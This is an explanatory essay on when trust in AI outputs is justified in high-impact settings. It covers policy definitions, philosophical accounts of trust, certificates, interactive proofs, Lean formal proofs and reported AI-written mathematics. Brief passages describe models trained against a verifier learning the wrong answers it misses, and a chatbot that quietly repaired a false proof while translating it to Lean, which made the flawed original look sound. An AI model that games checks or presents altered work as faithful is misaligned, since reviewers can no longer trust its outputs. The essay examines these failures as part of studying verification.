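# Verifiable and comparable AI outputs as conditions for trusting AI decisions in high-impact settings

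## When is trust in an AI's decision justified?

Artificial intelligence systems now help people decide who receives treatment, credit, public benefits or release from custody. For each case, a system produces an output, which may be an answer, a classification, a score, a plan or a recommendation. The decision is the action that a person takes, or a machine takes automatically, based on that output. Outputs can be wrong, and the person acting on one often cannot tell. Two properties help determine whether anyone should rely on an output. It is verifiable if someone can establish whether it is correct, and comparable if someone can compare it on the same terms with the output of another system, a person's judgment or a standard.

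A hypothetical hospital tool illustrates the difficulty of knowing when to trust an AI's decision. It sorts 20,000 scans a year into urgent and routine, and radiologists read the urgent ones first. Of the 20,000 scans, 200 (1%) show something that cannot wait. The tool catches 190 of these and misses 10, a detection rate of 95%. The routine pile may hold as many as 19,810 scans, and radiologists cannot tell from the label which 10 the tool missed. Overall accuracy is not much help either, since a tool that marked every scan routine would be right 99% of the time and would miss all 200.

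### Which decisions count as high-impact

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (full text in the policy archive AGORA), on the use of AI by US federal agencies. It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas, including civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; and human health and safety. Agencies must also presume that certain uses are high-impact, among them patient diagnosis, eligibility for benefits, and determinations about bail, sentencing and parole, unless an official explains in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. A use can be high-impact whether or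 not a human oversees the decision, so having a radiologist review a diagnostic tool's output would not take the tool out of the category.

To count as high-impact under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must operate in a listed area, according to the translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The listed areas include health care, medical devices, energy, student assessment, and evaluations such as those for jobs and loans, and the president can add others by decree. The act took effect on January 22, 2026, but the responsible ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.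 The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the Korean category with a similar one in the EU's AI Act, "high-risk".

The two texts can treat borderline cases differently. The American test in M-25-21 depends on how much weight the output carries in the decision, so it might not cover a credit score that an officer glances at among a dozen other papers. The Korean text has no such condition and explicitly names loan assessment. M-25-21 also binds only federal agencies, so it would cover the invented tool in a federal veterans' hospital but not in a private clinic. The two texts still share enough to support a working definition of a high-impact setting as a use in which an AI output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety, health or livelihood.

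### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so evidence that users trust a product doesn't show that they should. Researchers broadly agree that trust should rest on trustworthiness; *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical system's predictions because she has delegated the task of making them. It is harder to say what it means for trust to rest on trustworthiness.

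*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) starts its account of trust with vulnerability. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because she knows that the score may be wrong and that a wrong score may lead to a default. Trust requires that someone has something to lose, so the paper dismisses experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. The invented hospital is an awkward case for this account because the radiologists rely on the tool, while the patients bear most of the loss and may never learn that it exists.

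Jacovi and Miller argue that people accept this vulnerability because they want to anticipate what the system will do. They use the word "contract" for a stated behaviour that the user expects the system to keep up, such as being correct or not discriminating by race. They also show that trusting a model to be correct is more specific than believing that its average score is high. Suppose a model is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now tell where it is reliable and use it only for salaried applicants. The radiologists in the invented hospital can't do this, because they know the rate of misses but not which scans are the misses.

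Jacovi and Miller hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Polished interfaces and good models often occur together, since both come from well-funded projects, but the interface does not make the predictions right. If someone secretly made the predictions worse, this user would still trust the model. One could therefore test for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust the system, then damaging or improving it and measuring again. The more their trust changes with the system, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and Miller accept the odd-looking consequence that someone can place unwarranted trust in a system that fully deserves trust, and may never be harmed by doing so.

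Radiologists' trust in the invented tool fails this test if nobody checks what the scans in the routine pile turned out to show. Suppose a software update made the tool miss 50 urgent scans a year instead of 10. Without those checks, the radiologists would carry on as before. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even before the update, when the tool was working as advertised. Trust can follow quality only if someone checks the tool's results and tells the people who rely on it what they found.

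The causal definition leaves out how much trust is appropriate. A department might lower its trust whenever the tool got worse and still trust it too much at every point, just as a thermometer can rise and fall with the temperature but always read five degrees high. Jacovi and Miller mention that other researchers speak of trust "calibrated" with trustworthiness, and the definition does need to include the level of trust as well as its cause. Trust is better understood as warranted when reliance on a system is caused by what the system can be counted on to do, and matches it.

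### What there is to verify

Writers on AI use "verification" for several different jobs, and evidence that does one of them often gets credit for another.

Output verification establishes whether a single output is correct. A second radiologist verifies an output when she reads a scan that the invented tool has marked routine. If she finds a bleed, the output was wrong. System verification establishes whether a system meets its specification across the cases it is meant for. The specification defines what counts as a correct output or acceptable behaviour. If the hospital's specification allows the tool to miss at most 5% of urgent scans, the tool just meets it in a year when it misses 10 out of 200. Claim verification establishes whether what a developer or user says about a system is true. The supplier might say in its brochure that it tested the tool on scans from twelve hospitals, and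 someone with access to its records could find out whether it did. In all three kinds of verification, the verifier is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the output, system or claim.

Validation establishes that a system, or the specification it meets, serves the purpose people use it for. Engineers have long distinguished it from verification. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a philosophical paper on computer simulation, uses the standard definitions. Verification concerns whether the program faithfully represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution, and validation concerns how well the model represents the real world for its intended uses. For a triage tool, the specification takes the place of the mathematical model. Suppose the specification counts a scan as urgent only if it shows bleeding, but the department also needs to catch blocked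 arteries. The tool could then pass every verification test without marking scans that show only blocked arteries as urgent.

Two results are comparable when known steps relate them to the same reference, so that the difference between them is meaningful. A reference is the standard against which people score outputs, such as expert labels or later outcomes. If one tool misses 10 urgent scans in 200 and a rival misses 6, but different panels of doctors decided which scans were urgent, the difference may come entirely from the panels.

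### Is a good record enough?

Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses (extrinsic trust) or because she cites respectable studies for her conclusions (intrinsic trust). Much of the philosophical dispute is about which of these should be the main basis for trusting a computer program.

The argument for judging a system by its behaviour starts from the limits of human attention. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek explain that such a person cannot access all the steps, or cannot check them in the time available. Most scientific computing is opaque to everyone in this sense. If believing a result required going through the steps, nobody would be entitled to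 believe the results of a large simulation, and Durán and Formanek think this conclusion is plainly wrong.

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine, where a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. Computational reliabilism applies the same idea to computer systems, so someone is justified in believing an output if the system that produced it is reliable. Reliability is always relative to a task. A recent restatement, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), builds this into the definition, so a tool's record on adult scans would not by itself justify accepting its outputs on scans of children.

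Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have often used treatments that demonstrably work without knowing why, and that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than a plausible explanation. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies computational reliabilism to medical AI and similarly concludes that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust the outcomes, and that more transparency is not always necessary.

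Under computational reliabilism, a good score is not enough to justify trust. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability, which are verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether differently built models give the same result), a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They rank expert knowledge by itself as weak, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation as stronger. They also expect people to give reasons for thinking that each of these methods is reliable, but they say they do not know where that chain of reasons ends.

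Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives an example of a classifier whose high score does not justify believing its output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They had more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was more than memorised noise. Durán argues that these results still don't justify believing that a person is a criminal because of his face. That seems right, because the network had learned to tell two sets of photographs apart, and nobody had validated the inference from that difference to criminality.

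Under Durán's reliabilist definition, an algorithm is reliable when it produces true outputs most of the time. A weakness of this definition is that it counts the invented tool as reliable, since marking every scan as routine gives a true output 99% of the time. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the theory does not specify how high the rate of true beliefs must be. They argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes and may have to differ for false alarms and misses. They draw on a well-known puzzle about a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. He can be said to know this if he risks only a small fine, but he ought to check the opening hours if being wrong would ruin him. Not all philosophers accept that stakes can change what a person knows, but the dispute hardly matters in practice, because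 everyone can agree that stakes change what a person ought to check.

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism locates reliability in the wrong part of the process. A belief forms in a person, who can make a mistake even when the computer works correctly. They describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice concludes beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful. The same output is thus part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another, so testing the software alone doesn't establish how reliable the software and its user are together.

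The reliabilist view relies almost entirely on verifying and validating the system, so nobody has to check the individual output at the time of the decision. This is a major practical advantage, since a hospital that had to verify 20,000 outputs would have no use for the tool. But the view is not useful for catching individual errors, because a justified belief that the tool finds 95% of urgent scans does not help anyone find the other 5%.

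### Must the reasons be open to inspection?

Others want to see why the system gave the output it did. Durán, who opposes this view, describes it as holding that a person is justified in believing an output when someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and she has reasons to think that account is accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for a strict version. She argued that people should build models that are interpretable from the start, such as short rule lists or point scores, rather than attach explanations to opaque models afterwards. Such an explanation is a second model that approximates the first, so it misleads wherever the two differ, and if they never differed, the original would be unnecessary. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models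 must be less accurate, particularly for data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of previous convictions.

Durán's criticism conflates two things under "transparency", access to a model's real workings and explanation methods such as LIME. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction and might report that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu. Rudin's objection to methods like LIME is a reason to prefer access to the real workings, so evidence that explanations after the fact are unreliable does not weaken her position.

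Durán's more serious objection is that explanations are circular. He argues that one cannot justify an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it, and that looking inside the face classifier would only confirm that it measures the distance between the eyes very consistently. But this example is less damaging to explanations than he intends. He concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could use them to show that the network ignored whatever was scientifically relevant in the photographs. A reader who learns that the classifier labelled a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth knows that she should disregard the label. Inspection may therefore be better at showing that trust is unwarranted than at justifying it.

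Whether trust is justified also depends on the user. Jacovi and Miller set two conditions for intrinsic trust: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and this reasoning must agree with the user's existing beliefs about what counts as good reasoning on the subject. A layperson may be able to follow a small decision tree but cannot judge whether it is sensible without knowing how specialists approach the problem. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations help people catch errors. South Korean law nevertheless requires operators of high-impact AI to give a "meaningful explanation" of the outcomes and of the main criteria behind them, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley.

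Inspecting an AI's reasons can help people check a particular output when it matters, which a good track record cannot do. Inspection is more useful when the reasons are easy to check. If a benefits system refuses a claim because the claimant earns more than the limit, she can compare the figure with her payslip in a minute and appeal if it is wrong. But if a triage tool marks a scan as routine because it found no abnormal region, the only way to check that reason is to look at the whole scan, which is the work the tool was supposed to postpone. A sensible reason also does not guarantee a correct output, because a model, like a doctor, can reason sensibly from a blurred image and still be wrong.

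### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

A third group of philosophers thinks that the discussion so far has been about something other than trust. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On the accounts of trust that Ryan takes most seriously, trusting a person means expecting some goodwill from her, or holding her to a commitment for which she can answer. A program has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible, so people can only expect it to perform, as they expect a bridge or a lift to. Ryan worried that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who make and deploy the systems. A survey by Durán treats the dispute as one about an "extra factor" in trust, and contrasts such sceptics with defenders of the idea of trusting AI.

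Part of this disagreement is over the word "trust". Jacovi and Miller restrict their theory to automation that users credit with something like intentions, and accept that in other cases the attitude could be called reliance. If warranted trust is defined as reliance with the right cause and at the right level, the word "trust" can be dropped without changing the meaning. The radiologists still need to know how many urgent scans the tool misses, whether they call their attitude trust or reliance.

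Ryan's argument is stronger when we consider what a patient is owed. A patient whose urgent scan was left in the routine queue can demand an explanation from the hospital that bought the tool and the supplier that described it, but not from the tool itself. To do so, she needs to know whether what they said about the tool was true. Ryan's view therefore makes verifying their claims central. A record of the tool's performance is still just as necessary, and it also serves as evidence of whether people kept their word.

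Few patients could examine such evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt give a large role to certifiers, independent bodies that assess systems against recognised standards and whose assessments others can rely on. They ask developers to give these bodies a "construction model", a document listing the system's main components, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in use and what they have done about them. This brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary, though only the certifier has to look inside the system. The patient must then trust the certifier, which Schmidt and Blatt think is reasonable in most cases in liberal democracies, where free speech allows outsiders to expose a certifier's misconduct, but unlikely to be reasonable where nobody can expose it.

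## What makes a single AI answer checkable?

A patient who relies on a certifier has to trust the certifier's judgment of a whole system. For some individual answers, the person who receives the answer can check it herself, without a certifier, in far less time than it took to find. This works only if someone can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer.

### Finding and checking

Suppose a university has to fit 60 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. This is a graph colouring problem. Each exam is a point, an edge joins any two exams that share a student, and each point gets one of three colours, which must differ from the colours of the points it is joined to. There are 3⁶⁰ ways to assign the slots, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Good algorithms skip most of them, but nobody has found one that is fast on every graph. Checking a proposed timetable is easy.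 If 150 pairs of exams share a student, a clerk only has to confirm that the two exams in each pair are in different slots. She doesn't need to know how a program found the timetable or how often the program has been right before. The timetable is a certificate for the answer "yes, a timetable exists", meaning extra information that makes the answer easier to check than to find.

Suppose the program reports that no timetable exists. It may be able to list four exams that all clash with one another and so cannot fit into three slots, which the clerk can confirm by checking six pairs. But many sets of exams that need a fourth slot contain no such group of four. Nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no" that is always short and exists for every such set, and most researchers who study the question suspect that there isn't one. The clerk may therefore have to repeat the whole search to confirm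 a "no", even though she can confirm a "yes" in minutes.

The hypothetical hospital tool's urgent labels are similarly easier to check than its routine ones. If it marks a scan as urgent and outlines a bleed, a radiologist can confirm or dismiss the finding within seconds, but she has to read the whole scan to check a routine label.

In theory, checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, describes a verifier that questions two provers separately and compares their answers. With this method, a verifier of modest speed can check a computation exponentially longer than any it could run. A prover can also rewrite a proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a small random sample of its symbols. These results apply to computations, where the program and its input determine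 the correct result, so they don't help a radiologist decide whether a shadow on a scan is a bleed.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it rejects wrong answers and complete if it accepts right ones. It needs both properties, because a verifier that rejected every answer would be sound but would never accept a right one.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness and soundness for an interactive proof, in which a prover claims that an answer is correct and a verifier asks it questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. Write F\*(x) for the correct answer to a question x. Completeness requires that, for every x, some honest prover can get the verifier to accept F\*(x) with certainty. Soundness requires that no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer with a probability above a small number s,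 called the soundness error. This must hold however much computing power the prover has, and even if it knows exactly how the verifier works. The verifier must also be faster than the honest prover, because otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

The probability in this definition comes partly from the verifier's random questions, so a verifier can reduce it by asking more of them. A simple example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, one round takes about 3 million steps, while the ordinary method of multiplying A and B takes about a billion. A wrong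 C has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 independent rounds. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) develops interactive checks for linear algebra results and requires them to have perfect completeness, meaning they never reject a correct result from an honest prover.

Most verifiers used on AI outputs have no proven bound on their soundness error, so people can only measure how often the verifiers fail. In a hypothetical case, a verifier filters 2,000 answers from a model, 100 of which are wrong.

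| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 1,815 | 185 | 2,000 |

Filtering reduces the error rate from 5% of all answers to 0.55% of accepted answers (10 of 1,815). But someone has to review the other 185 answers, more than half of which are correct.

The 0.55% depends on the model as well as the verifier. Suppose the same verifier still rejects 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, but filters 2,000 answers from a worse model that is wrong half the time. It accepts 950 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 9.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. The 90% is also an average over the wrong answers the model gave, whereas a soundness guarantee covers the worst case. If developers trained the model to produce answers the verifier accepts, the training would reward the kinds of wrong answer that the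 verifier fails to reject, and the measured rate would no longer hold.

### Certificates and formal proofs

If the 60 exams had to fit into two slots instead of three, a program could supply a certificate for either answer. It puts one exam in the morning, every exam that clashes with it in the afternoon, every exam that clashes with those in the morning, and so on. Either this produces a timetable or the program finds a ring with an odd number of exams, each of which clashes with the next. The ring proves that no timetable exists, because morning and afternoon can't alternate all the way around an odd number of exams. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and others call a program that supplies a certificate with every answer a certifying algorithm. This is the strongest arrangement, because the user only has to trust the short program that checks certificates. A bug in the main program may leave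 the user without a valid certificate, but it can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer.

Where there is no short certificate, a verifier can sometimes check an answer by questioning the prover. Amit and colleagues point out that these interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the question). This includes showing that no three-slot timetable exists, although the prover may need an astronomical amount of time to answer. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive proofs to a model checker, a program that checks whether a hardware or software design satisfies a stated requirement.

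Proof assistants such as Lean check a much wider range of claims. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The same kernel can check proofs from any area of mathematics, while a certifying algorithm needs a separate checker for each problem. But somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Lean also lets users leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add their own assumptions as axioms, so a reader has to confirm that a finished proof has no gaps or unwanted axioms.

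### Models that prove their own answers

Certifying algorithms and hand-written proofs need a person who understands the problem well enough to solve it. Amit and colleagues wanted a trained model to provide its own proofs. They describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from this whether 42 is right. A self-proving model would give the answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. The researchers propose training such a model either on transcripts of exchanges that the verifier accepted, or by having it practise with the verifier and learn from the exchanges that succeed.

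Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. A well-known certificate for this problem shows why the proof can be so short. Suppose the model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

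The rate at which a self-proving model convinces the verifier also puts a lower bound on the model's average accuracy, without the need for an answer key. Suppose the model convinces the verifier on a share β of questions. The verifier accepts a wrong answer on at most a share s of all questions, so the model must be right on at least β − s of them. If β is 96% and s is 1%, the model is right on at least 95% of questions. This bound applies only to the mix of questions used to measure β, but soundness protects Bob on his own question whatever the mix. However, the model may give Bob the right answer and fail to prove it, and then he has to ask again or look elsewhere.

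Amit and colleagues rely on a verifier that people write by hand for each task and prove sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes this dependence and explores using trained models as verifiers. A trained verifier could work on tasks for which nobody knows how to write one. But without a proof that it is sound, people would have to measure how often it fails, as with the invented filter.

People may be tempted to stop checking a system that keeps passing checks. *Trustworthy AI*, an outline from TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, describes a "cycle of trust" in which a system earns trust when its solutions consistently pass formal verification. This is a reasonable description of how people come to trust a system, but that trust is a poor reason to skip the next check when it takes a fraction of a second.

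Checking answers one at a time is also often easier than proving a whole system correct in advance. Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that no procedure for certifying that an AI system pursues its intended goals can do all three of the following: be sound, cover every input and finish in a reasonable time. A procedure can do any two. A verifier that checks a single answer doesn't try to cover every input, and for many decisions the person affected cares about only one.

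### Tests and citations

Programmers check most code with test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Agarwal uses sorting to explain what tests leave out. People can prove that a sorting procedure puts every possible list in order, but success on many lists does not prove this. A program that fails only on lists with repeated entries would pass a test suite of 20 lists if none of them had a repeat.

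Thousands of tests can miss an error if they all leave out the same check. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small components, built for language models, that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. Of 28 training runs, 23 produced a component that the researchers could prove correct for chains of every length, under stated conditions. A component from one of the other five runs answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it ran until its answer settled. But the language model reads the answer earlier, when the component was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proof procedure rejected the component because it took too many steps, which the test could not detect.

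Tests can also reject correct answers. The SWE-bench benchmark gives a model bug reports from real software projects and runs tests on the model's fixes. OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions in its audits of one version, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 and of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in July 2026. This can happen when a test requires something the bug report never mentioned. Suppose a report says that a form should refuse negative ages, but the hidden test passes only if the error message is "invalid age". A fix that displays "age must be positive" does what the report requested and still fails. In a benchmark, such tests lower the scores of models whose code works. If developers also use the tests for training, models learn to guess what the test's author had in mind.

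Cited sources are weaker still. An AI system might tell a nurse the maximum daily dose of a drug and link to a leaflet. She can open the leaflet and confirm that it gives that figure, which takes less time than searching for it herself. This shows that the system reported the leaflet accurately, but the leaflet could be out of date or apply to adults when the patient is a child, and the system may have missed a newer warning that contradicts it. A citation is therefore a certificate only of what the source says, and the nurse needs other knowledge to determine the right dose.

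The nurse may also misread the leaflet. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. Human reviewers, however, sometimes make mistakes. Repeating Freivalds's test reduces the error because each round uses new random numbers, but repetition helps much less if a tired reader makes the same mistake each time. How well people catch wrong recommendations is a separate question that has to be answered by experiment.

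### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results, and because only some have formal proofs, they help show what formal checking adds. In February 2026 the company tried an unreleased model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish that such work is correct without expert review. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof in Lean could contain errors.

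The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credited experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. Lean's kernel would reject a sign error that breaks an argument,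 because the next step would no longer follow.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof when Infobae wrote about them in late November. If each group has one main result, roughly 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be right or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the results without a Lean proof. Specialists have to check those by reading the argument, and the writing sometimes makes this hard. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

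One of the best-known results in the collection is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof, on which Kim's research now partly depends, had still not passed review, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report from late November.

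The withdrawals and revisions don't give an error rate for the collection, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the other papers anyone has read closely. The advisory group of mathematicians that the company consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make it easier to judge how much one can infer about the model from its successes.

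### When the formal proof and the paper differ

A paper can remain unverified even when its result has a Lean proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a long paper claiming that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Lean accepted an accompanying formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

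Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the cause with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot this true statement with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would conclude that the original argument was sound. The usual procedure encourages such repairs, because it involves revising the Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not check the code against the original argument.

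OpenAI's theorem may still be true despite the mismatch, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI has said its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof if it states the theorem faithfully, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma can't, because Lean has checked a weaker lemma.

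Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts. A mathematician can still check a particular translation, although the researchers found this delicate and very slow to do by hand.

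None of this is possible when the proof is secret. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reported that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is available, outsiders can't check whether it is correct or even whether it exists.

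### The specification gap

A formal proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what people meant. For example, a theorem about the whole numbers from 1 to 10 might begin with two inequalities that set this range. If the person formalising it reverses both, each number has to be at most 1 and at least 10, which is impossible. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion about these numbers, because a claim about every member of an empty set is true, but the proof establishes nothing about the numbers from 1 to 10.

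A correct statement can also leave out something that people care about. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, each with a formal proof that others could rerun. The company said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. Lean, which checks the proofs, can't detect this, because whether a theorem is new depends on what other people have written. Similarly, a clerk can verify that no student in the exam timetable has two exams at once, but the timetable may still assign 900 candidates to a hall with 400 seats if nobody included the hall's size in the specification.

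Mathematicians and timetablers can usually fix a specification once they see what is missing, but in many high-impact settings nobody can write a complete one. A hospital cannot write a formula for which arrangements of pixels count as a bleed. If it could, it would have little need for a learned model. The hospital could instead define a correct output by the patient's actual condition, but it may learn that condition late or never. Whether a case is "urgent" also depends on how long the patient can safely wait, and experienced doctors may disagree about that.

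Hiring is less well defined. An employer can require a nursing licence, and a program can check whether each applicant has one. But there is no comparable definition of the best candidate. One manager may value experience and another the ability to learn, without either being wrong. Applicants' views and the law also matter in deciding which reasons are fair.

A sentencing statute might allow between two and five years and list factors for the judge to consider. The judge then has to weigh punishment, deterrence and the prospects of reform, which can point to different sentences for the same person. No fact about the case makes 38 months correct and 41 months wrong. A prediction that the defendant will reoffend can turn out to be false, but predicting reoffending is only part of the judge's decision.

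Agarwal makes a similar argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Engineers certify aircraft controls and medical devices by defining a target, measuring how far the system departs from it, and setting a tolerance. She argues that alignment has no such target because human values cannot be completely formalised, so nobody can say whether improving a substitute measure makes a system more aligned. The argument fits sentencing better than diagnosis, since a patient either has a bleed or does not. People can still verify the parts of a decision that they can specify. A judge's assistant can check that a proposed sentence falls within the legal range, even though no program can prove that it is the right sentence.

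A partial check doesn't establish whether the facts it relies on are true. The proofs in *Attention at Absolute Zero* take the component's inputs as given, so how well the language model reads them still has to be measured. Similarly, a benefits system could prove that it had applied the income limit correctly to the figure in its records. But if it had misread the claimant's payslip, the refusal would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

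## Can people tell when the AI's recommendation is wrong?

When no program can check an AI's output, a person usually has to. A radiologist looks at the scan, a caseworker reads the file or a judge weighs the risk score, and each can accept the system's recommendation or overrule it. Hospitals and agencies hope that the person and the AI together will do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. For that, the person has to reject the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

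### What an explanation has to do

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation, hoping it will expose mistakes, but in most experiments it hasn't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a joint decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

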